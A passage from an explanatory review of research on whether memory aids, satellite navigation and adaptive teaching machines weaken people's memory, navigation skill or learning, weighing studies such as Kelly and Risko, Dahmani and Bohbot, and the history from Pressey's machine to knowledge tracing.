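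Some of their conclusions don't follow from their analysis. They say the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but they tested neither factor. They also call North Americans more susceptible based on a negative coefficient, although they had coded positive numbers to mean a stronger Google effect. So their paper is poor evidence for the size of the effect, and controlled experiments on saved lists are more informative.

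### Why people remember less of what they save

Megan Kelly and Evan Risko, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, have run many of those experiments, often using only paper. Participants study a list of words and write each one down. For the first three lists, they may look at their notes during the memory test, so they come to trust them. Before the fourth list, the researchers warn one group that the notes will not be available and let the other group assume that they will. Then they take the notes away from everybody. The people who expected to have their notes recall fewer words, and the difference is usually large, with a d of 0.8 or more. The Psychologist was therefore right that a notebook is enough to produce this effect.

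Kelly and Risko think the loss begins while people are studying. Someone who expects to keep a record has little reason to repeat the words or link them into a story, since that takes effort and seems to gain nothing. Studying less leaves them with a weaker memory, which does no harm while the record is available and which they may never notice. If the record disappears, they do worse than someone who never had one. Richmond and Taylor (2025) reviewed the laboratory research in *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* and list this as one of the established costs.

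Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, tested the explanation by letting participants decide how long to study a list. Those who expected to keep the list spent less time on it. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (Donet, Marshall and Serra, 2025) summarises the results and reports that people who knew they would lose the list tended to use memory techniques without being told to. These differences in study time and technique accounted for part of the gap in recall.

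However, much of the gap remained after Kelly and Risko had allowed for effort. This may be because study time and people's own reports are rough measures of effort, since two people can look at a word for three seconds while only one of them tries to learn it. There may also be a second cause that nobody has identified. Kelly's doctoral thesis, *On the effects of external support on memory and metamemory*, examines the memory loss in a wider range of conditions and concludes that reduced effort explains it "at least in part".

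Other findings fit the effort explanation well. People tend to remember a word that differs from its neighbours, such as the one tool in a list of animals, without trying, and they still do when they expect to keep the list. They also remember the gist. In a 2020 experiment by Lu, Kelly and Risko, people who relied on an outside record more often "recalled" words that had never been on the list, as one would expect if they had remembered the theme but forgotten the details.

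People are also poor judges of how much they remember. Adrian Ward, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked people to answer trivia questions either with Google or on their own. According to a news feature in Nature, those who had used Google were more confident in their own memories afterward. Elizabeth Marsh of Duke University suspects that the previews on a page of search results make the material feel familiar before anyone has read it. Ward's experiment is closer to a test of Thamus's second prediction, that readers would seem wiser than they were, than any evidence from the ancient world. Its result also fits the table above, where the clearest large figure is for confidence.

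### What people gain from the record

People do better on memory tasks while they have the record available. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (Burnett and Richmond, 2025) compared the size of this gain across experiments. It was larger when researchers made people use the aid than when they let them choose, perhaps because people with a choice sometimes rely on their memories when they shouldn't. Aids also narrowed the differences in performance between people, more for adults than for children, so someone with a bad memory and a good list can do nearly as well as someone with a good memory.

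Saving information may also help people remember what they study next. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone of the University of California, Santa Cruz, had students study a file of words, save it or not, and then study a second file. Students remembered the second file better when they had saved the first, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. The benefit appeared only when saving was reliable and the first file was long enough to be a burden, which was the case with eight words but not with two.

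This bonus is less dependable than the gain on the saved item. Other researchers have found it in young adults but not in older ones. *Psychologists find smartphone screenshots can cause a profound degree of "digital amnesia"* (Dolan, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which people who took a screenshot of an image remembered it less well and did not remember anything else better. If there is no bonus, the value of an aid depends on how well people do with it compared with how badly they do when it fails.

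### Do reminders stop people learning to remember?

People offload intentions as well as facts. Reminders help a great deal with prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at breakfast. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, a 2026 study, participants had to email a researcher 48 hours after a meeting. Those who set a reminder or scheduled the email in advance were more likely to send it on time than those who relied on memory.

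Craig Fellers, a former student of Storm's, studied what happens when the reminders stop. He and Storm published the results in a 2026 journal article, and *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* (Fellers, 2024) appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. Students sorted words into categories on a screen while following two extra rules, such as pressing the spacebar whenever a word had a double letter and whenever it had three syllables. In one round they followed both rules unaided. In another, with different words and rules, the screen bolded and underlined the words that one of the rules applied to.

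With the markings, the students caught 93 per cent of the words they were meant to catch. Fellers then told them there would be no more reminders and had them carry on. They then caught 24 per cent of the words for the rule that had come with reminders, compared with 39 per cent at the same stage of the round without reminders. The effect size (d) for this difference is 0.36, between small and medium.

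A larger experiment added reminders that told students in red letters to press the spacebar. After the reminders stopped, students caught 27 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a rule they had practised unaided. The rest of that experiment repeated the earlier design and produced almost identical figures with almost the same number of students, so the two experiments may share participants. Fellers also ran a version with four rules and reminders for two of them, in which the loss was too small to tell from chance (26 per cent against 29). He suggests that the more complicated instructions led students to keep watching for all four. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes the published article as having two experiments, and the numbers of students match the two in which the loss appeared.

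Setionago's headline overstates the results. The students had missed practice at a rule they had first seen a few minutes earlier, which is different from losing a skill they already had. In the first of these experiments, the loss did not spread to the other rule, which they had followed unaided throughout. After the reminders stopped, they caught 35 per cent of the words for that rule, the same as at that stage of the round without reminders. After the more explicit red reminders, they did worse on that rule too, catching 31 per cent against 40 without reminders, so very insistent prompts may make people less watchful in general. Fellers and Storm warn that they tested university students online over a short period, and that long-term use of reminders may have different effects.

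Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, studied what people think about while they wait. They had 320 students learn pairs of words such as "dune" and "manor". When "dune" appeared later in another task, the students had to press a key and type "manor". Some students expected on-screen reminders and others did not. The researchers occasionally interrupted to ask what they were thinking about. In the second session, students who expected no reminders were thinking about the word pairs roughly 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for those who had been promised them.

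Then the researchers withheld the promised reminders from some of them. Those students got 15 per cent of the pairs right, while a comparable group that had never expected reminders got 29 per cent. When the reminders did appear, the students who had trusted them got 76 per cent right. A third group, told there was an even chance of a reminder, got 75 per cent with it and 21 per cent without it. That would average 48 per cent if the odds were as stated, far better than the 24 to 29 per cent scored by students who had no reminders at all. So on these figures, even a reminder that fails half the time is worth having, unless it fails on the occasions that matter.

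### Is memory itself getting worse?

The losses described so far are of particular things, such as a list, an image or a rule for pressing a key. According to a feature in Nature, researchers have found effects on specific tasks but no convincing evidence of a broader decline, in which people who stop memorising lose the ability to memorise. That is the popular fear, and Daniel Schacter, who studies memory at Harvard, told Nature that there are "all kinds of dire predictions" about it. The effort explanation gives some reason to expect the ability to survive. Participants who know that their notes will be gone study harder and remember more, so they can still memorise when they have a reason to. But an experiment lasting an hour can't rule out a slow decline over twenty years.

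Kang and Malvaso used survey data from 36,542 British adults, collected in 2011 and 2012. Interviewers played a list of ten words and asked people to repeat as many as they could, once straight away and once after another task. Daily internet users did better than people who never went online, with a d of 0.55 on the first test and 0.49 on the second, after allowing for age, sex, income, education, marital status and whether people lived in a town. Daily users differed little from people who went online several times a week (0.07 and 0.05), so most of the difference was between people who used the internet and people who didn't.

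Kang and Malvaso suggest that going online exercises memory, because users have to remember where they found things. Their data fit the opposite explanation equally well. Someone whose memory is failing may find passwords and menus too difficult and give up on the internet. The survey recorded everyone once, as they note, so it can't show which came first. They also didn't account for people's health, which could affect both memory and internet use.

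Jared Benge and Michael Scullin asked a similar question about old age in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025). They pooled 57 studies of about 411,000 adults with an average age of 69. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not. If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over several years, users also declined more slowly, and the link remained after researchers adjusted for education, income and health.

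Following people over time helps, but dementia develops for years before it is diagnosed, and early, unnoticed decline may discourage people from using new devices. The studies also group together very different habits, such as video-calling grandchildren and putting every appointment in a phone, though only the second offloads memory. Company and the challenge of learning something new may benefit users, while offloading does nothing or even slight harm.

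An experiment can avoid these problems by deciding at random who goes online. Slegers, van Boxtel and Jolles did this in 2009 with healthy older people who had no experience of the internet, and found that learning to use it had no effect on their mental abilities. That is some reassurance for people who start late. But these people, like nearly everyone in the studies that Benge and Scullin pooled, had spent decades remembering things without a search engine. A child who has always had one may never build the habits that the older people had. To test this, researchers would have to vary how much children rely on such tools, follow them for years and measure their memories without the tools. No study described here has done that.

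As feared, people forgot the particular things they stored elsewhere, but no one has properly tested whether storing things elsewhere weakens memory in general, which was also feared.

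## Did satellite navigation weaken people's sense of direction?

People make less effort to learn a list they expect to keep, and drivers who expect spoken directions at every turn have just as little reason to learn the road. Satellite navigation is a memory-extending tool because it stores a map and plans the route for the user. It works out the user's position from satellite signals and gives directions along the way. Researchers usually call it GPS, which is strictly the name of the American satellite system.

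Critics have raised four fears about satellite navigation. The mildest is that people learn little about a route when a device guides them. Nova (2008), in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, quotes a warning that a user whose batteries failed would be "instantly lost with no idea how to get back safely". A more serious fear is that years of guidance weaken people's ability to find their way, even in places where they have never used the device. Some people also fear that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation, shrinks from lack of use. Others worry that drivers will follow directions that lead them somewhere dangerous.

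Researchers can test in an afternoon what people learn about a route. Loss of skill takes years to appear, and testing for it means putting people in an unfamiliar place without the device. Measuring brain shrinkage requires scans several years apart, and measuring danger requires accident records. Researchers have studied route learning far more often than loss of skill, brain shrinkage or danger.

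### Two ways of finding the way

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways people find their way without a device. Someone walking from a station to a new office can learn where things are in relation to one another, for example that the office is behind the church and the river runs east of both. With this mental map, she can work out another route if a street is closed. Or she can learn a sequence of actions, such as turning left at the bakery and right at the bank. This takes little thought and suits a daily commute, but the sequence no longer works if a street along it is closed.

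The two methods depend on different parts of the brain. Using a mental map requires the hippocampus, which people also use to remember events in their own lives. Following learned turns requires the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to either area impairs the method that depends on it but not the other.

An instruction such as "turn left in 500 metres" resembles a link in the chain, because it pairs a place with an action. The driver can obey it without knowing where anything is, choosing between routes or keeping track of which way her destination lies, so it gives her no practice at mental maps. At most it gives her practice at learning turns, and perhaps not even that, because the device announces each turn when it comes up and she need not remember it for next time. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving simulator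 experiment in which people who had heard spoken directions took longer when they later tried to repeat the route.

Topete's team questioned 249 students and found that they used satellite navigation most often to check traffic and arrival times, and that they relied on every function less in places they knew. Someone who checks the traffic but chooses her own route still has to navigate, so counting how often people open the app may overstate how much navigating they have given up.

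### What people learn on a guided route

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes the best-known experiment, by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues. Sixty-six people walked to six places in a town, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two had a mobile phone with GPS, 23 had a paper map, and a researcher led the other 21 along each route once before they walked it alone. The phone users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and showed less knowledge of the routes when asked to sketch them afterwards. The people who had first been led by a researcher arrived fastest.

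Phones in 2008 had small screens that often could not show the walker's position and destination together, and many participants were new to the technology, so the poor walking times may be weak evidence about modern phones. The comparison of what people learned also has a weakness. Jarrett implies that phone users drew worse sketches than map users, but in their summary, Dahmani and Bohbot mention only the gap between phone users and guided walkers, who had already seen every route once.

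Later experiments gave mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, includes six experiments that compared people's knowledge of a place after they had explored it with or without GPS. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. However, one of the two favourable experiments let people consult the device during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their sketch maps than people who had asked for directions, but no more landmarks. One experiment that found no difference gave people navigation glasses for three months, so it is more relevant to lasting skill than to learning a route.

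In one of the unfavourable experiments, by Münzer and colleagues, people with route guidance made fewer mistakes on the way than people with a map or a compass, but afterwards they knew less about the layout of the place. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, a later paper by Ishikawa and Takahashi, reports that people whose device showed them a route simply followed it, and recognised fewer scenes from the walk than people with a paper map on which no route was marked.

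Researchers disagree about why this happens. Dahmani and Bohbot think guided people stop engaging with their surroundings because they have no decisions to make. Gardony and colleagues attribute it to divided attention, since people can't watch a screen and a street at the same time. Their device gave only the distance and direction of the goal, so users still had to choose their turns, yet they remembered the place less well. This suggests a device can interfere with learning even when it leaves the decisions to the user, though both explanations could be true.

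Javadi, Emo and colleagues at University College London looked for signs of these decisions in the brain (*Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, 2017). They taught 24 young adults the streets of Soho, in central London, using a study pack and a two-hour tour. The next day, the volunteers lay in a scanner and watched ten films of walks through the area. In five films, they pressed a button before each junction to choose the shortest way to a destination, and were right about 80 per cent of the time. In the other five, the screen showed them which button to press.

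When the volunteers found their own way, activity at the back of the right hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more connections than the last one, and fell as they entered a street with fewer. The researchers think this part of the brain was calling up the possible paths ahead. The pattern disappeared when the volunteers followed instructions.

Scientific American's *The Brain Takes a Guided Tour of London* overstated the result by reporting that brain activity in these regions "switched off" when people followed satnav instructions. Only the link between activity and the number of streets disappeared, and nobody in the scanner was using a satnav. Hugo Spiers, the senior researcher, told the magazine that it was "just a one-off study" and that nobody knew the long-term consequences. In the scans, guided people seem to skip the mental work of learning a street plan, which helps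 explain why they learn less. The scans cannot show whether the ability to do that work declines.

### Do heavy users lose the skill?

Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and interviewed them to estimate how many hours each had used GPS in their life. The drivers then explored two mazes on a computer without any guidance, since the fear is that GPS weakens people's own sense of direction.

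One maze had twelve paths leading out from a centre, with landmarks such as pyramids and a mountain range in the distance. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to a hidden object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids now tended to go wrong, while drivers who knew where the object lay in the landscape could still find it. In the other maze, the drivers had to remember which of eight paths they had already visited. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

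Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse on several measures. GPS hours had a correlation of −0.22 with map drawing and −0.26 with the number of landmarks drivers noticed, which corresponds to about 5 and 7 per cent of the variation in those scores. GPS hours had no clear link with how quickly people learned either maze.

The paper reports 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze scores, 16 of them as statistically significant. If GPS made no difference, about three would be expected by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain them all, but they amount to far fewer than 16 separate findings because they come from the same few people answering related questions and doing related tasks.

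After about three years, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime tended to have declined most, with correlations of −0.68 for one maze score and −0.52 for map drawing. These correlations look large, but they are imprecise because they come from only 13 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. For the researchers' main measure of mental-map navigation in that maze, which combines two rounds of the test, the correlation was only −0.15, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.50.

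People who navigate badly may use GPS more because they need it, but Dahmani and Bohbot argue that this does not explain their results. If it did, they say, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as poor, but the correlation between hours of GPS use and self-rating was 0.07.

This argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and the drivers apparently did not. Their self-ratings had no clear link with their scores in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more errors when the researchers rearranged the paths, and Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that these people were overconfident. If self-ratings are this unreliable, they cannot show that the heavy users started out as good at navigating as everyone else. The follow-up evidence is even weaker, because the interval for the correlation between GPS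 use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which excludes almost no possible value.

Other researchers usually find that people who use GPS more rate their sense of direction lower. Miola and colleagues pooled 18 studies and reported three average correlations.

| What the studies measured | r with GPS use | 95% interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 3% |
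| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 6% |
| Finding the way (wayfinding) | +0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | 0.5% |

The correlation of −0.18 means that GPS use is associated with about 3 per cent of the variation in people's knowledge of a place. If 200 people were split evenly into heavier and lighter users, and both measures followed bell curves, about 56 of the 100 heavier users would fall in the bottom half for knowledge of a place, compared with 44 of the lighter users. The difference is real if the studies are sound, but GPS use would be a poor way to predict who will get lost.

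The wayfinding figure is not statistically significant. Even if it were, it would not show whether GPS weakens people's sense of direction, because nearly all the experiments behind it tested people while they were using the device. Miola's team says that evidence on wayfinding without GPS is lacking. They also rated 69 per cent of the 23 studies at moderate or high risk of bias. Few of the experimenters showed that their tests were reliable, and none reported hiding from the people who ran the study which participants had used GPS. The person marking a sketch map, for example, does not need to know this.

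To improve on earlier work, Topete's team had 61 students follow set routes through a virtual campus, then point towards buildings they could not see and place them on a blank map. Those who said they depended more on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. But the scale measures how much people feel they need GPS, and a poor navigator would feel that from the start. Reported use of turn-by-turn directions, the function most likely to weaken navigation skills, had a weaker correlation of −0.23, which could have been chance in a group this small. The team suggests that the effect may run both ways, with unconfident people relying on GPS and then getting less practice.

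The largest studies found no link. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested about 820 Americans (822 in the abstract, 817 in the methods section) with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that predicts how well people find their way in real places. Players study a map, close it, and steer a boat to a series of goals. People who relied more on GPS did not travel further to reach the goals. The sample was large enough that the researchers would very probably have detected even a small link, and they measured reliance with Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire, minus one item. However, the questionnaire covers only the past month, and the game tests how well players remember a map they have just seen, not how well they learn a new place by travelling through it.

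Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 drivers with an average age of 71. Those who used GPS more often did no worse on tests of orientation and memory, though they rated their own sense of direction lower. Morrissey's team points out that most of these drivers had learned to find their way decades before satellite navigation became common. The results may therefore not apply to people who have had a phone since childhood.

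In Morrissey's study, GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year and non-users about 5,500. Among the drivers who did worst on an orientation test, users drove about 6,400 miles and non-users about 5,000. GPS may have given poor navigators the confidence to go out, which can matter a great deal to an older person's independence. But people who drive a lot may also be more likely to get a satnav, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

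A better test would randomly assign people to use GPS or go without it for several years, then have them all find their way somewhere new with no device. The closest experiment so far is the one with navigation glasses, whose participants wore them for about three hours a week over three months. Their wayfinding did not measurably change, but three months is a short time for a skill to fade, and Miola's team rated the study at high risk of bias. Topete's team reports that Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation for more years took less efficient routes and remembered the layout of those routes less well. He controlled for spatial aptitude, but he did not assign people to use the device, and his test had only three trials.

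### Does the hippocampus shrink?

The fear about satellite navigation's effect on the brain owes much to research on London's taxi drivers. To get a licence, a black-cab driver has to learn the layout of about 25,000 streets, a course known as the Knowledge that usually takes three or four years. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found that the back of the hippocampus was larger in these drivers than in other people. According to Scientific American, the difference was greater in more experienced drivers. The researchers later compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who work in the same traffic but follow fixed routes, and the taxi drivers again had more tissue in that region.

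People with a large hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers, so Katherine Woollett and Maguire scanned trainees before and after the course. They reported in 2011 that the hippocampus had grown in those who qualified but not in those who failed. This is the best evidence that learning a very large map can change the adult brain.

The brain growth seen in London taxi drivers does not show that relying on a satnav shrinks the same region, though many people draw that conclusion. Spiers compares learning London's streets to bodybuilding, and says that people who rely on a satnav are not working out these parts of the brain. But the taxi drivers built up extra tissue through years of intense study. Ordinary motorists never had that tissue to lose, and they give up much less practice when they switch on a satnav than a trainee driver puts in.

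In a recent experiment, more modest navigation training did not change the volume of the hippocampus, or of any part of it that the researchers measured separately. Zheng and colleagues, in *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes*, published in *eLife*, randomly assigned 75 young adults to one of three programmes of ten two-hour sessions. One group learned to find buildings in a large virtual city, another practised memorising words, and the third watched educational videos. The navigation group got much better at learning new parts of the city, and the patterns of communication between other areas of their brains changed.

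Twenty hours of practice is tiny compared with the Knowledge, so this result doesn't contradict the taxi studies. It does suggest that navigating more or less for a few weeks wouldn't noticeably change the size of the hippocampus. Zheng's team also notes that researchers have not consistently found larger hippocampi in good navigators. If the link between size and skill is that unreliable, a small difference in a GPS user's brain would be hard to interpret. The experiment also tested whether training makes the region grow, whereas the fear is that disuse makes it shrink. None of these researchers scanned people before and after years of relying on satellite navigation.

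Some people also worry that satnavs could contribute to dementia, because trouble with navigation is among the earliest symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. But an early symptom is not a cause. People in the early stages of the disease may start using a satnav because familiar roads have become confusing, so a survey could find more dementia among satnav users even if the devices were harmless.

### Following the device into danger

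People have followed these devices into trouble. In 2009, a mother and her six-year-old son were stranded for days in Death Valley, California, after she followed a GPS route onto a remote track, and the boy died. In 2012, three Japanese tourists in Australia, following their satnav, tried to drive to an island across the mud of Moreton Bay at low tide. They abandoned the car as the water rose and got out safely.

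Dahmani and Bohbot describe the danger of relying on GPS after losing the skill to navigate without it. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally find their way by the wind, the patterns of snowdrifts and the stars. A GPS device gives the most direct line between two points, whether or not that route is safe. If the device breaks down, a traveller who has relied on it too heavily may die. Losing the same skill is far less dangerous in a city, where a lost driver can ask for directions.

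Accident stories don't show whether satellite navigation makes travel more dangerous overall, because crashes the devices prevent don't make the news. Miola's review includes an experiment in which people made fewer driving errors with GPS than with printed directions. Morrissey's team thinks the devices may make older drivers safer by sparing them the effort of finding the way. A fair test would compare accident rates with and without satellite navigation for similar drivers on similar roads. The known accidents do confirm that some users trust the device over what they can see through the windscreen.

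On the scale set out earlier, the fear that people would learn less about the routes they follow proved correct. The fear that they would follow their device into danger proved partly correct. The fears that they would lose the skill of navigation and that their hippocampus would shrink were never properly tested.

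## Did adaptive teaching machines harm pupils?

The same lesson can bore one child and confuse another. Socrates thought a good teacher would adapt his words to each pupil, which a written text could never do. From the 1920s, psychologists tried to build machines that adapted to each pupil, promising every child something close to a private tutor. Critics expected these machines to make schooling mechanical and lonely, replace teachers, encourage rote learning and let pupils avoid hard work. Once the machines had become computer programs, parents also objected to the records that companies kept on their children.

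### How teaching machines came to adapt

As a boy, the psychologist Sidney Pressey was often bored in class because he could learn faster than his teachers taught, according to Ohio State University's *Sidney L. Pressey*. In 1924 he showed other psychologists a machine about the size of a portable typewriter. It displayed a multiple-choice question in a small window, and the pupil answered by pressing one of four keys. Normally the machine counted the right answers and moved on after each press, but if the teacher raised a lever at the back, the question stayed in the window until the pupil answered correctly. In 1927 Pressey described a version that dropped a question from the drill once the pupil had answered it correctly twice in a row. This version was minimally adaptive, because it used a record of the pupil's answers to choose what to show next.

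Few schools wanted the machine. According to Audrey Watters's post *The Automatic Teacher* (Hack Education, 2015), a Chicago firm began selling it in 1930 for $15, when a year's schooling cost about $29 per pupil. The firm gave up with 69 of its 250 machines unsold.

B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist known for training pigeons with rewards, took up the idea in the 1950s after visiting his daughter's class. According to Watters's *The Engineered Student*, he objected that every child had to work at the same pace, which penalised both the quick and the slow. In *Teaching Machines* (1958), he described a device that showed one short item, called a frame, at a time. The pupil wrote in a missing word, pulled a lever to uncover the correct one, and compared the two. For example, six frames taught the spelling of "manufacture". The pupil copied the word, filled in the part it shares with "factory"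 and the part it shares with "manual", supplied some missing letters, and then spelled the whole word.

Skinner made the steps so small that pupils would rarely make mistakes, because he thought that giving a wrong answer strengthened it. Every pupil saw the same frames in the same order. Quick pupils finished sooner, and the machine repeated frames that a pupil had got wrong, but nobody received a different explanation.

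Norman Crowder, who had trained technicians for the US Air Force, thought mistakes were useful because they showed what a student had misunderstood. Knowledge Jump's *Branching (Intrinsic Programming)* describes how he applied this idea in books where each page gave some information and a multiple-choice question, and each answer sent the reader to a different page. A wrong answer led to an explanation of the mistake, and the reader could then try again. Crowder's AutoTutor did the same with pages on film.

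The casebook *Computation in Linguistics* points out limits of the method. Students only had to recognise a right answer, not produce one, and the author had to foresee every mistake. A student asked to make "We went" negative might think of "We not went", but the program could correct this only if the author had listed it. Crowder's books also kept no record of a reader's mistakes, so someone who made the same mistake five times got the same explanation each time.

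The British inventor Gordon Pask built a machine that kept such a record. In 1956 he, his wife Elizabeth and their colleague Robin McKinnon-Wood applied for a patent that covered SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor. It trained people to use a key punch, which made holes in cards for machines to read. Bird and Di Paolo describe how it worked in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. A trainee saw a character, and a light showed her which of the twelve keys to press. The machine timed each correct response and stored the result as an electric charge, which was larger for faster responses. The charge for each character set how long she had to find it next time and how bright the light would be. As she got quicker at 7, the light for 7 faded and finally went out. If she began to miss it, the light came back and she had more time.

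Pask's prototype made all the characters harder or easier together, so trainees swung between finding the task too hard and too easy. Adjusting each character separately solved this. With two 35-minute sessions every working day, SAKI could bring a novice to expert speed in four to six weeks. Pask estimated that this was 30 to 50 per cent faster than other methods, but he was judging his own invention. About fifty machines were sold or leased, some to buyers who wanted a status symbol more than a trainer.

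Adaptive machines were expensive. The website teachingmachin.es (2018) lists SAKI at $3,000 and the first AutoTutor at $3,000 to $5,000. FORUM (1964), a British magazine for teachers, lists an AutoTutor at £295 and a machine for Skinner's kind of program at less than £15. So most pupils who used a teaching machine in the 1960s probably used one that barely adapted to them, and many of the fears are about such machines.

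### How a program estimates what a pupil knows

Cheaper computers let teaching programs adapt to each pupil in much more detail. The best-known result is the Cognitive Tutor, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the 1980s, mainly for school algebra. A pupil solves an equation on the screen one line at a time. The program compares each line with the correct steps and common mistakes that its designers have listed, and gives hints on request. It also estimates how likely the pupil is to have learned each small skill, such as subtracting the same number from both sides.

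Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the method, called knowledge tracing, in 1995. It uses four numbers:

- P, the current estimate that the pupil has the skill
- s, the chance of a slip, when a pupil who has the skill gets the step wrong
- g, the chance of a lucky guess by a pupil who lacks it
- t, the learning rate, or the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill picks it up while working on the step

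The program first revises P in the light of the answer, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

After a right answer: P′ = P(1 − s) ÷ [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

After a wrong answer: P′ = Ps ÷ [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

It then allows for what the pupil may have learned from the step:

New estimate = P′ + (1 − P′)t

Suppose the estimated chance that a pupil has the skill is 0.40, the slip rate is 0.10, the guess rate is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15. Of 100 such pupils, 40 have the skill, and of these 36 answer correctly and 4 slip. The other 60 lack the skill, and of these 12 guess correctly and 48 get it wrong. So 36 of the 48 right answers come from pupils with the skill, and a right answer raises the estimate to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from pupils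 with the skill, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.08, and the chance of learning then raises it to about 0.22.

The Cognitive Tutor usually treats a skill as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95. With these figures, a pupil reaches that level with two right answers in a row, but a pupil who starts with a wrong answer then needs three. The program gives the second pupil more practice, as a patient teacher would. In its basic form, the method crudely assumes that pupils never forget a skill and that they all slip at the same rate, so a careless pupil who understands the algebra gets the same low estimate as one who does not.

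### What the critics feared

The fear of mechanised and lonely schooling was strongest among people who saw school as a community. Eric Linfield, a teacher trainer and former head of a junior school, wrote in FORUM that a teaching machine best suited a person learning alone. He asked how it could help children grow into responsible citizens with social skills, and concluded that "Man does not live by information alone." The historian Stephen Petrina later made a related criticism, arguing that Pressey's machine trained children to fit a standard, though Pressey had meant it to give them individual attention.

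Linfield also worried about rote learning. He thought the machines could become what the textbook had been for his readers' grandparents, when children learned by heart, and he noted that most available programs dealt with facts.

The idea that machines would replace teachers was so common that Time's *Programed Learning* opened with it and answered "Probably not." Skinner and Pressey both insisted that machines would free teachers from drudgery. Crowder felt less need to reassure anyone, according to Ultican's *Machine Teaching Requires Behaviorist Approach*, which draws on Watters's history of the machines. Kenneth Austwick of the University of Sheffield, writing in the same issue of FORUM as Linfield, complained that both supporters and opponents assumed children would spend most of their time on the machines.

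Some teachers thought pupils would come to depend on the machine and struggle with ordinary lessons and books. Skinner accepted that this was "indeed a problem", but replied that all good teachers must wean their pupils, and that a program should no longer use its own aids by the end.

Hardly anyone in the 1960s seems to have worried about surveillance. Skinner's machine recorded every answer on a paper strip, which he considered an advantage because the strips showed which frames confused people. Fears about such records became prominent half a century later, when they were kept on company servers.

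### Did pupils learn more?

Skinner predicted in New Scientist (1964) that in 1984 teaching machines would probably be the most conspicuous sign of a new technology of teaching. He had little evidence that they worked. Nearly 200 students at Harvard and Radcliffe had used his machines for part of a psychology course, covering about 200 pages of the textbook in a median of 14½ hours. They told him they had learned much more in less time, but he had not tested them on the material.

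J. F. Leedham, a Leicestershire head teacher, tested his pupils and reported in FORUM that the spelling programs typically improved scores by about 40 per cent, for example from 9 words out of 20 to 13. He thought this meant only that the machine had relieved the teacher of a small job. He also gave 23 able children part of an AutoTutor course in mathematics. They made few mistakes and learned a good deal, but did not much enjoy it. Leedham had no comparison group for either test, so ordinary lessons might have done as well.

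Patrick Suppes's group at Stanford was teaching arithmetic through a teletype connected to a computer. Its 1966 paper, *Arithmetic drills and review on a computer based teletype*, summarized research that found students with well-written programs learned some material as well as an ordinary class did, in somewhat less time.

Programs that respond to each step did better. A 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, which he also presented in a talk (VanLehn 2012), compared tutors by how often they respond to the pupil. Researchers had commonly believed that more frequent interaction always improved teaching. They expected the most from human tutors because the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had reported in 1984 that pupils with their own tutor scored two standard deviations above an ordinary class. If that were typical, the average tutored pupil would beat about 98 per cent of the class.

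| Kind of tutoring | d that researchers expected | d that VanLehn found |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks only the final answer | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Software that responds to each step | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Software that also asks about the reasoning behind a step | between 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.40 |
| A human tutor | 2.0 | 0.79 |

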